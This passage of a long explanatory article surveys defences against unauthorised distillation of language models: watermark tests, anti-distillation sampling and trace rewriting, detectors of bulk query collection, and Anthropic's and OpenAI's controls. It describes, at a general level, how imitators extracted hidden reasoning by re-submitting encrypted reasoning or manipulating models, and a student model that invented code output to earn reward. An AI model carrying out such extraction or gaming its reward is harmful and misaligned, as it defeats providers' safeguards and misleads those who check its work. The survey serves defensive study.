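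A service can answer with someone else's model. If Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a test of those answers would find Claude's style and any watermark, whether or not Moonshot had trained on Claude's output. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

Even a small error rate matters when an owner tests many models. Xu and colleagues saw no false alarms among 100 innocent students, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also produce none about one time in 20. Suppose an owner uses such a test on 100 models, five of which are copies. If the test detects 55% of copies, it will on average flag 2.75 copies and 2.85 innocent models, so about half the accusations will be false. The owner can reduce that share by requiring a much lower p-value, if the assumptions behind the p-value hold.

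### What a convincing test would need

A provider would have the strongest case if it prepared before anyone trained a student. It could watermark its answers to suspicious accounts with a key that it used nowhere else. If that key's pattern then appeared in a student, it would be much harder to attribute to public text, although an account holder might have published or sold the answers. The provider would also have to choose the test, the number of tokens and the threshold before examining the suspected student, since an examiner who tries enough tests will eventually find one that points to the teacher.

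The examiner could then repeat the test with 999 decoy keys. If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the highest score, provided nothing else in the test favours it. Marked prompts do favour it, because a model that copies from them reproduces the real key's pattern and none of the decoys', even if it never trained on the teacher. The examiner would therefore also need to test models known not to have trained on the teacher, such as ones released before it. An earlier version of the suspect would show whether the trace appeared at the time of the alleged copying. Unrelated models trained on web pages from the same period would show how much of the trace comes from public text.

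A test that doesn't use a watermark should include other plausible teachers among its candidates, and "none of them" must be a possible result. Its published error rate should come from teachers that weren't used to set the threshold, since the false accusations in Rawat and colleagues' test involved such teachers.

The teacher's owner has an interest in the result and reason to keep its key secret, so an independent examiner should hold the key and run the test on the suspect's actual weights. Even then, a positive result would show only that the teacher's text had reached the student. To show who collected the text, the examiner would need other evidence, such as account records or the suspect's training data.

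## Changing outputs so that they teach less

An examiner can trace a student to its teacher only after someone has trained the student. A provider can act earlier, by altering the teacher's answers so that they stay useful to readers but work poorly as training data. This is called anti-distillation. Most research on it concerns reasoning traces, because students learn a lot from them and a provider can change them without changing the final answer.

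Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as a pair of inequalities. Let *T* be the original teacher and *S* a student trained on its answers, and let *T*′ and *S*′ be the teacher with altered answers and a student trained on those. The provider wants

accuracy(*S*) − accuracy(*S*′) > δ, with accuracy(*T*) − accuracy(*T*′) ≤ ε,

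where δ is large and ε is small. A provider could meet both conditions by printing nonsense followed by the right answer, so there also has to be a condition that protects the reader. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, require every altered trace to stay similar enough to the original.

The first inequality is hard to guarantee because the imitator moves second. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the problem as a game. The provider chooses outputs that maximise the student's loss, knowing that the imitator will then choose the training method that minimises it. The provider usually doesn't know which student model or training method the imitator will use.

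### Early versions for classifiers

Researchers first tried this on classifiers. "Prediction Poisoning", from the same group as "Knockoff Nets", proposed changing the probabilities a classifier returns, within a fixed limit, so that training on them moves the student's parameters in as unhelpful a direction as possible. One version never changed the most probable label, so customers who wanted only the label were unaffected. An imitator could train on the labels alone, but would learn less from each query.

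Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, adaptive misinformation, uses the fact that classifiers tend to have low confidence on the borrowed and artificial pictures that imitators send. It returns accurate probabilities when the classifier is confident and increasingly wrong ones as its confidence falls, so most honest customers still get accurate results. The defence is harder to apply to a language model, because an imitator's request for a worked mathematics problem can look exactly like a schoolchild's.

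### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks each token. As in Xu and colleagues' fingerprint, a small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. The teacher's owner chooses tasks it wants students to do badly on, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on them.

Suppose the proxy took one small training step on a token *t* that the teacher might write next. Its loss on the chosen tasks would change by

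Δₜ = ℓ(θ + η∇log *q*ₜ) − ℓ(θ).

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, *q*ₜ is the probability the proxy gives to the token, ∇log *q*ₜ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the token more probable, and η is the size of the step. If Δₜ is positive, learning this token would make the proxy worse at mathematics. The owner wants the teacher to write more tokens of this kind, as long as they are also plausible. It therefore replaces the teacher's probability *p*ₜ with one proportional to

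exp(log(*p*ₜ)/τ + λΔₜ),

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher samples as usual. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The new probabilities are 36% and 64%.

Computing Δₜ directly would require a training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a token. Savani and colleagues avoid this with some calculus. For a small step, Δₜ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, that of ℓ and that of log *q*ₜ, and an inner product is the same in either order. So instead of moving the proxy towards the token and measuring the loss, they move it a small distance ε in the direction *g* that increases the loss, and measure the token's probability:

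Δₜ ≈ [log *q*ₜ(θ + ε*g*) − log *q*ₜ(θ)] / ε.

The owner computes *g* once and keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one that is slightly worse at mathematics. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Running each copy once gives the bonus for every token in the vocabulary.

The researchers used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, which had itself learned from R1. The Qwen proxy and the Llama student had 3 billion parameters each. Running two proxies of that size probably came close to doubling the computation for each token, though the relative increase would be much smaller with a very large teacher.

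*Antidistillation Sampling* compares its method with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse to learn from. When only the temperature was raised, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the traces left the student worse off than no training at all. Antidistillation sampling had this effect while the teacher was still 70% accurate. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the effect did not depend on guessing the student's architecture.

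As λ rises, the traces become strange, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of what a reader loses. The researchers' examples come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a setting where the teacher was 82% accurate, one trace was nearly normal but called a girl in the problem "Stingy Betty". At 71%, another trace began by repeating the word "fiber" and included a statement that it was not designed to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly. At 28%, a trace filled with fragments of English and Chinese still ended with the right answer.

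### Training the defence into the teacher

DOGe (defensive output generation), also from 2025, changes the teacher instead of the sampling. According to Ding and colleagues, it trains the teacher to keep giving good answers while moving its token probabilities away from those of a proxy student. This training changes only the teacher's final layer, and the owner doesn't have to run a proxy while serving customers. But the owner can't adjust the defence's strength without retraining, as Ma and colleagues point out.

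Ding and colleagues say that DOGe's designers tested it only on students with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues found that DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy more than their own method did and harmed students less. DOGe's traces look plausible at first but can be hard to follow, and Hartman and colleagues show one that contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". Hartman and colleagues left DOGe out of their experiments because they expected its training to make the teacher lose other abilities. All three groups were promoting competing methods, so their criticisms should be read with some caution.

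In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a small added component, called an adapter, to adjust the teacher's logits without changing its parameters. They move a proxy student one step in the direction that most increases its loss on the teacher's traces, then train the adapter to shift the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy. The shift is largest where the proxy's next-token predictions are most uncertain, and it applies only to tokens to which the proxy assigns high probability. Other terms in the training objective keep the teacher's behaviour close to the original.

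The two goals can push the adapter's parameters in opposite directions. If *u* is the gradient that preserves quality and *a* is the one that hinders students, each training step uses *u* + *wa*, where

*w* = max(0, κ − (*u*·*a*)/‖*a*‖²).

The fraction measures how far the quality gradient already points in the anti-distillation direction, and κ is the minimum the researchers will accept. If the fraction is 0, *w* equals κ. If it is −0.5, because preserving quality would undo some of the defence, *w* rises to κ + 0.5 to compensate.

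Once the adapter is trained, the owner can multiply its adjustments by any number from 0 to 1. The owner could therefore protect some answers more than others without retraining, and needs no proxy at that stage. Dao and colleagues report that the teacher kept nearly all its accuracy and fluency on reasoning tests while students learned much less from it. The paper is from October 2026, so there has been little time for independent testing.

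They also saw a failure in antidistillation sampling that they call anti-distillation hacking, in which the teacher keeps its accuracy by giving the right answer after incoherent reasoning. This would count as a success on a test that scores only the answers.

### Editing the finished trace

A provider can avoid interfering with the teacher's reasoning by editing the trace only after the teacher has finished. The edit leaves the final answer unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy.

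Ding and colleagues' method, PART, makes two kinds of edit. The first removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". A token changes a student's parameters more when the student gives it a lower probability. If only two tokens are possible and the student gives the correct one a probability of *p*, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a token with a probability of 10% produces a gradient nine times as long as one with 90%. Many of the low-probability tokens in the teacher's traces were self-talk, which contained little information about the mathematics.

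The second edit moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. People often read arguments in this order, for example when a textbook states a lemma before proving it. A language model usually has to write out the steps before it can reach a conclusion, so a student model that learns to state conclusions first will often get them wrong.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters makes both edits, adding about 4% to the computation for a teacher the size of R1. The researchers trained Qwen students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on original and edited traces, then tested them on mathematics, coding and science. Editing lowered the students' average scores by 6 to 12 points. The largest student's score fell from 54.2% to 46.9% on AIME 2024, a secondary-school mathematics competition, and from 92.7% to 89.7% on MATH500.

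Collecting more data did not make up for the edits. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6% after training on edited traces from a collection of 114,000, and 49.9% after training on unedited traces from a different collection of 17,000. Even so, students still learned a great deal from traces edited with PART. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from solved only 26.7% of the AIME problems as released. Theirs was a slightly different version of the model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large student still learns most of what it could from the traces.

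In a survey of 31 people covering 124 comparisons, most judged PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. The survey measured how informative the traces seemed, not whether people could learn from them or find mistakes in them.

Ma and colleagues had a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rewrite whole traces. They began with a plain instruction to make a trace less useful for training. Another model then proposed variations of the instruction, and the researchers scored each by how much it lowered the accuracy of proxy students. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters that trained on traces rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Their accuracy fell by as much as 61.3% compared with students trained on the original traces. The same kind of rewriting can also plant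 a fingerprint.

The rewriting also made the teacher more accurate, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues had used, and the much larger rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to correct its outputs. An imitator in the experiment could also have skipped the protected teacher, since anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and train on its full traces.

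Two attempts to get around the defence failed. Students did even worse when the imitator first paraphrased the traces with a program, or used a training method that gives more weight to informative steps. The paraphraser was fairly simple, and a more capable model might have repaired the reasoning instead of just rewording it.

Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead of rewriting them. Other researchers had found that a few sentences in a trace, which they called thought anchors, strongly influence everything that follows. To find these, Hartman and colleagues identify the parts of the teacher's attention mechanism that repeatedly focus on the same few earlier sentences, and score each sentence by how much attention it receives. They then delete up to *k* sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks, and taking the highest-scoring ones first. They never delete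 the problem statement or the final answer. The method requires one extra pass of each trace through the teacher, but no proxy.

Students generally lost more accuracy on MATH and GSM8K as the researchers deleted more sentences. But the deletions did not harm students on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, and made little difference to the smallest Llama student on MATH. The table compares the method with antidistillation sampling, using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracy is a percentage, and the quality score is a Qwen model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well each trace would serve as an example of good reasoning.

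| Change to the traces | Teacher's accuracy, MATH | Quality, MATH | Teacher's accuracy, GSM8K | Quality, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 4.62 | 88.9 | 4.89 |
| Up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 4.34 | 88.9 | 4.68 |
| Up to 15 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 3.32 | 88.9 | 1.73 |
| Up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7 | 2.56 | 88.9 | 1.06 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting tested | 53.8 | 4.44 | 38.6 | 3.04 |
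| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting tested | 40.2 | 2.97 | 11.4 | 1.35 |

Both methods look bad in the GSM8K comparison. Even the weakest sampling setting lowered the teacher's score by 50 points, so the table doesn't show how gentler settings would have done. Deletion didn't change the answers, but it destroyed the traces. Raising the limit from 20 sentences to 30 removed only about 15 more tokens on average, which suggests that almost nothing was left to delete, and at that point the method is close to hiding the reasoning altogether.

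Deleting a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake" can also mislead a reader, because the mistake stays in the trace without the warning.

An imitator may also notice the damage and discard the worst traces. Hartman and colleagues found that about 59% of a typical trace from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content, which a simple filter can catch. The student recovered some of its accuracy when the imitator asked each question four times and kept the longest reply, with an added filter for repetition. Asking again did not help against deleted sentences, but deletion left other detectable signs. On MATH, traces with up to 30 deletions were 2.75 times as surprising to a separate language model as the originals, while antidistillation sampling raised this measure by no more than 7%.

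### When the student keeps training

According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, earlier tests of these defences measured the student right after distillation, its training on the teacher's answers. But an imitator who wants the best possible model would probably go on to reinforcement learning. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, trained students by distillation alone, by reinforcement learning alone, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning, all on the same mathematics questions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests.

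| Student | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The combination did best for all five students. It beat reinforcement learning alone by more than 6 points for the Llama and Gemma students, but by only about half a point for the two larger Qwen students, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers lacked the resources to test the combination on students with more than 3 billion parameters.

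Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for seven of the eight models compared, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. The exception was a Qwen model specialised for mathematics, which tended to write code and then invent its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because writing code this way often led to correct answers, while distillation replaced the habit with the teacher's way of reasoning.

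Distillation prepares a student for reinforcement learning by increasing the number of problems it can solve at least occasionally. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, eight attempts give it a 0.8% chance of producing at least one correct answer for the training to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57%. In experiments that let students make up to 128 attempts at each question, distillation raised the share they could solve by more than reinforcement learning did, even though the distilled students were less accurate on a single try.

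A defence works against this kind of imitator only if a student trained on the altered traces still performs worse after reinforcement learning. The researchers tested antidistillation sampling this way at several strengths. The low, mild and high settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The table gives the same three-test average as before. The Llama experiment used a different teacher and harder questions than the experiment above, and did not include the high setting.

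| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5 0.5B, before reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 0.5B, after | Llama 3.2 3B, before reinforcement learning | Llama 3.2 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poisoning | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

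Low and mild poisoning lost their effect on the Qwen student after reinforcement learning. The mildly poisoned student at first scored 7 points lower than the one trained on unaltered traces, but it finished slightly ahead. The researchers conclude that an imitator would benefit about as much from poisoned traces as from unaltered ones.

However, distillation on clean traces barely helped the Qwen student, so poisoning them had little benefit to remove. In the second experiment, reinforcement learning alone brought the student to 40.3%, and distilling on clean traces first raised that to 40.6%. The same procedure gave 41.6% in the first experiment, so the 0.3-point gain is smaller than the difference between the two experiments. The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from Minerva, one of the three tests, where clean traces added 2.5 points and poisoned ones added nearly as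 much.

The Llama student gained more from clean traces (3.6 points), but poisoning removed all of that gain. After reinforcement learning, low and mild poisoning left it 2 to 3 points worse off than if it had never seen the teacher's traces. The researchers suggest that it may have had a worse teacher, and they acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work. The paper's title is therefore too strong for its results, because one small student recovered from poisoning but another did not.

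Both experiments count against using the defence, because it makes the teacher worse. Two weaker settings did not noticeably harm the Llama student, even before reinforcement learning. The weakest setting that did harm the student also reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%. A teacher that started at 90% would fall to 81%, and its customers would get nearly twice as many wrong answers.

The researchers didn't put PART, trace rewriting or sentence deletion through the same test. All three methods keep the final answers correct for the reader's sake, so an imitator could discard the altered traces and train its student by reinforcement learning, using the answers to score the student's own attempts. The student would start out weaker than one first trained on good traces.

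### Summaries in place of reasoning

Commercial providers mainly use a simpler form of anti-distillation, in which they hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. This leaves the teacher's answers unchanged but gives the reader much less of the original reasoning than PART does. Ding and colleagues found close matches for 91% of the pieces of the original traces in PART's version and 18% in summaries. Hartman and colleagues add that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out important steps.

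Zhang and colleagues found that training directly on summaries could make a student much worse. Publishing summaries is still risky, because an imitator can learn from them which steps led to the answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a weak model reconstructed approximate reasoning from summaries and answers. The researchers collected the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the reconstructions, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

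On the two harder mathematics tests, the student then did about as well as students trained on full traces. The researchers had obtained full traces from the Claude and GPT models through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies. The reconstructed working had to teach the student to solve harder problems, but it didn't have to match the teacher's hidden reasoning.

The improvement came from the summaries, not the weak model. When the weak model wrote solutions without the summaries, training on them gave the student no advantage on the harder tests. Full traces may still be somewhat better than reconstructions. Students trained on reconstructions sometimes did worse on easy problems, and in a related experiment with an open teacher, a small advantage for full traces appeared after a second round of training.

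These results cover one small student model and only mathematics problems, and they don't include the providers' most capable models. The researchers expect summaries to reveal just as much about longer tasks such as programming, but they did not test this. For an imitator who can run reinforcement learning, a summary may do little more than add a processing step. Summaries can also keep passwords and other secrets in the hidden reasoning from reaching the customer.

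### Readers who need the full working

The Oxford researchers argue that no general defence applied to single answers is likely to stop distillation. In their example, a mathematician asks for every step of a proof so that they can check it, and an imitator sends the same request to train on the reply. If the provider leaves out steps, the reply is less useful to both. The information that makes an explanation complete also makes it good training material, and customers who dislike the missing steps can go to a competitor.

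The mathematician can at least see that a step is missing, but a reader may believe altered reasoning, so it can do more harm. Ma and colleagues found that stronger student models lost more accuracy from the rewritten traces, and they suggest that these models learned the corrupted reasoning better. A person who studied the same traces might learn it too. If a condition protects only the final answer, someone using a model to check an engineering calculation could still get a correct result with a misleading account of how to reach it.

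Some customers distil with permission. Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI has offered distillation as a service. A customer who pays for training data needs answers that train a model well, so a provider that sells such a service and poisons its other outputs has to know which customers have bought it.

Diao and colleagues propose leaving the probability of each answer unchanged but using the same random choices for similar prompts from different accounts. An honest customer still gets an ordinary answer, but an imitator who sends the same questions through 50 accounts gets near-copies instead of fresh samples. The defence does little against an imitator who sends different questions through each account, since every answer then contains something new.

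The Oxford researchers suggest two other approaches. A provider can refuse requests in a few dangerous subjects, where the loss to honest users is easier to justify. Anthropic's restrictions on hacking questions reportedly stopped Zhipu's attempt to learn from Claude Fable 5. A provider can also look for distillation in groups of related requests, since thousands of similar requests for proofs may stand out even when each one is unremarkable. That would leave honest customers' answers unchanged, but the provider would have to recognise the group while the requests were still arriving, even if they came through many accounts.

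## Detecting and limiting bulk collection

A teacher model can generate training examples indefinitely, but an imitator can collect them only while the provider keeps answering its queries. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the imitator can obtain. Providers therefore try to detect bulk collection and stop it early. They need a signal to measure and a response based on it, such as a ban, a delay or a charge. Any rule will let some imitators through and penalise some honest customers.

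### Unusual queries

PRADA, an early detector published by Mika Juuti and colleagues in 2019, monitored the pictures each customer sent to an image classifier. It measured the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier one that the classifier had assigned to the same class. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary photographs, but not for pictures made by Papernot's method, which are each a fixed step away from an earlier one. PRADA raised an alarm when the distances fitted the curve badly, so the owner needed no examples of attacks. But borrowed photographs show much less of this artificial regularity, and an attacker who divides the queries among many accounts leaves few to measure in each.

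For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test batches of 1,500 queries, which can come from one customer or many. A small model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A function *k* then measures the similarity of any two queries. If *x* and *x*′ are past queries from ordinary customers, and *y* and *y*′ are new ones, the test computes

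MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the average similarity is 0.50 among the ordinary queries, 0.60 among the new ones, and 0.45 between the two groups, the result is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. Two batches from the same source give a result near zero. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with each other.

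The table shows the percentage of batches that each of three methods flagged, averaged over 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The second method measures how far individual queries lie from ordinary ones, and the third is PRADA adapted to text.

| Method | No attack queries | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
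| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

When attack queries made up 5% of a batch (75 of 1,500), MMD missed about two batches in five. It had the most trouble with attack queries built from Wikipedia text, which resembled the ordinary inputs. The ordinary queries in each pairing came from a narrow source, such as film reviews or medical questions, while a commercial service receives requests on every subject. Queries from a hospital's chatbot may differ from the service's average traffic as much as those from an imitator collecting medical answers, so a provider that detects an unusual mix still has to find out why it is unusual.

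Some defences only watch queries, using the statistics of a customer's queries to decide whether to keep answering. Ideally, such a defence would leave honest customers alone and stop everyone who is extracting the model. Ari Karchmer proved in 2023 that no efficient defence of this kind can do both, even when the model is only a small decision tree, provided that a version of the noisy parity problem is hard enough. The attacker can disguise carefully chosen queries so that no efficient test can tell them from ordinary ones, while keeping a secret that makes the answers useful.

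The theorem concerns simple classifiers and does not rule out using other evidence, such as payment details or network addresses. But someone copying a language model may not need to disguise their queries. If a company forwards its own customers' questions to the teacher, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, the questions look like normal use because real customers wrote them.

### One prompt and thousands of variants

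Anthropic has published a prompt similar to some it saw in distillation campaigns. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt. Suppose ordinary customers send one like it once in every 100,000 requests. A day with 10 million requests would then include about 100 of them, give or take 10. If 20,000 arrive instead, chance cannot explain the increase, even though each one looks just like the ordinary ones.

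A prompt sent thousands of times a day may still have an innocent source, such as a software company that has built it into a popular product. But the company would probably send it from a few accounts in its own name, while Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts. The provider needs to see both the repetition and the spread over accounts, neither of which is visible in a single request.

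Judging requests one at a time also produces many false alarms, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. The table shows the results for 10 million requests.

| Share of requests that are abusive | Abusive requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
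| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If a provider banned accounts at the first flag, nine in ten bans would be correct in the first row, but fewer than one in ten would be in the last. Honest customers would also be more likely to be banned the more they used the service. If each honest request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

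Providers may not know how accurate their detectors are, because they have no complete record of which customers were imitators. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated the customers of an imaginary AI company, including campaigns spread over many accounts, and trained a detector on the simulated data. Lee used a score with a maximum of 1 that rewards finding abusive sessions without flagging honest ones. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, but 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have. In a real company, an imitator whom the detector flagged but the team had never discovered would count as a false alarm, and one whom both missed would not count as an error.

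### Making queries expensive

A provider can make false alarms less harmful by using a milder penalty than a ban. In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work, in which the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. A typical puzzle asks for a number that, when scrambled by a fixed formula, gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. In binary, each extra zero doubles the average work. The provider estimates how much each customer's queries have revealed about the model and sets harder puzzles for customers whose queries have revealed more. The researchers reported that attackers had to do up to 100 times as much computation, while ordinary customers had to do at most twice as much.

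The provider doesn't have to accuse anyone, and a misjudged customer only waits longer. But the puzzles are a weak deterrent to a company collecting expensive answers. If each puzzle took 100 seconds on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour, a million puzzles would cost about $1,400, compared with $50,000 for a million long answers in an earlier illustration. The method was also designed for classifiers, and an attacker can open new accounts so that each appears to have learned very little.

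### Accounts that share machinery

Several researchers have therefore looked for links between accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer ends. A campaign with many accounts needs a program to decide which account sends the next request, and this program can leave a pattern in the timing, whatever the requests are about.

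Suppose eight copies of a collection program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then moves to another account. About eight accounts are busy at any moment, so each is busy a fifth of the time. If 40 unrelated customers were each busy a fifth of the time, the number busy at once would also average eight, but it would rise and fall by about 2.5 either way. In the campaign it hardly changes, because an account that falls idle is soon replaced by another. Khilar measures this with the ratio

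*R* = variance of the total number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

Unrelated accounts give an *R* of about 1. In this example, the individual variances add up to 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4. If the total is always seven or eight, its variance is at most 0.25, and *R* is at most 0.04.

The method is mainly useful for extending a list of known offenders. Khilar's earlier test, based on the content of requests, had identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a campaign. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest among as many as 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. Within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen outsider between 92% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on how the campaign divided its requests. Even at 92%, about 240 of 3,000 outsiders would rank above a typical campaign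 account, which leaves a lot to investigate.

On the same commercial data, the method failed to find one kind of planted campaign when it had no known accounts to start from. Some ways of dividing the work among accounts leave no timing pattern, although they can slow the collection by 39% to 45% when account limits are tight. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign, so Khilar included one in the tests. Timing can show that the same software runs a group of accounts, but the provider has to look at its queries to decide what the software is for.

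### Anthropic's controls

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards concentrate on the hidden reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable training material, and don't stop anyone from saving ordinary answers.

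One group of measures limits where reasoning can be reused. Anthropic had found that some customers were sending the encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning back in new conversations and getting Claude to write it out in full. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, older Claude models with weaker protections can no longer read reasoning from the newest ones, and reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that made the original request. With two other recent models, accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation. These measures respond to reasoning that appears in the wrong place, so Anthropic does not have to judge anyone's intentions. They can also break legitimate software that edits or moves conversations, and some developers had to adapt their products.

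Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in a similar system that the company built to stop harmful answers. A classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that needs more. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of honest requests by mistake, and the second classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic.

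Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation safeguards below 0.1%. Estimating how many blocked requests were abusive also requires knowing how common abuse is, as the table of 10 million requests showed. Extraction attempts may be easier to recognise than distillation in general, since few honest customers have a reason to ask for hidden reasoning.

The remaining measures target accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an operation starting. That is fast enough to disrupt a large campaign but may be too slow to stop a small one. At the alleged Alibaba campaign's peak rate of about one request per account every 100 seconds, 14 accounts would send just over 1,000 requests in two hours.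 Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to improve their student model, though theirs included full reasoning traces.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so an attacker can no longer test different wordings for free. An honest customer may have to pay for a request that Anthropic blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges only for requests blocked by filters that it says have an error rate below 0.1%.

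The claimed fall of 90% to 99% comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own service. A company can count the extraction it recognises and estimate the rest, but if attackers have found a method it doesn't recognise, the measured amount will fall even though the real amount does not. The figure also leaves out what the same distillers collect from other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new safeguards. It also says that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which would be worth $25 million per trillion at the illustrative price of $25 per million.

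### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's account of the July campaign, which it linked partly to Moonshot, shows why limits on individual accounts are not enough. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that used an extraction pattern, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Each user sent about four requests on average, too few to reach a usage cap. OpenAI found the group through the pattern the prompts shared, then banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning and did not break its encryption.

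In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions much like Anthropic's. It now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, as OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse extraction attempts, and it checks both requests and outputs. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that OpenAI limits the reuse of reasoning between conversations, models and organisations.

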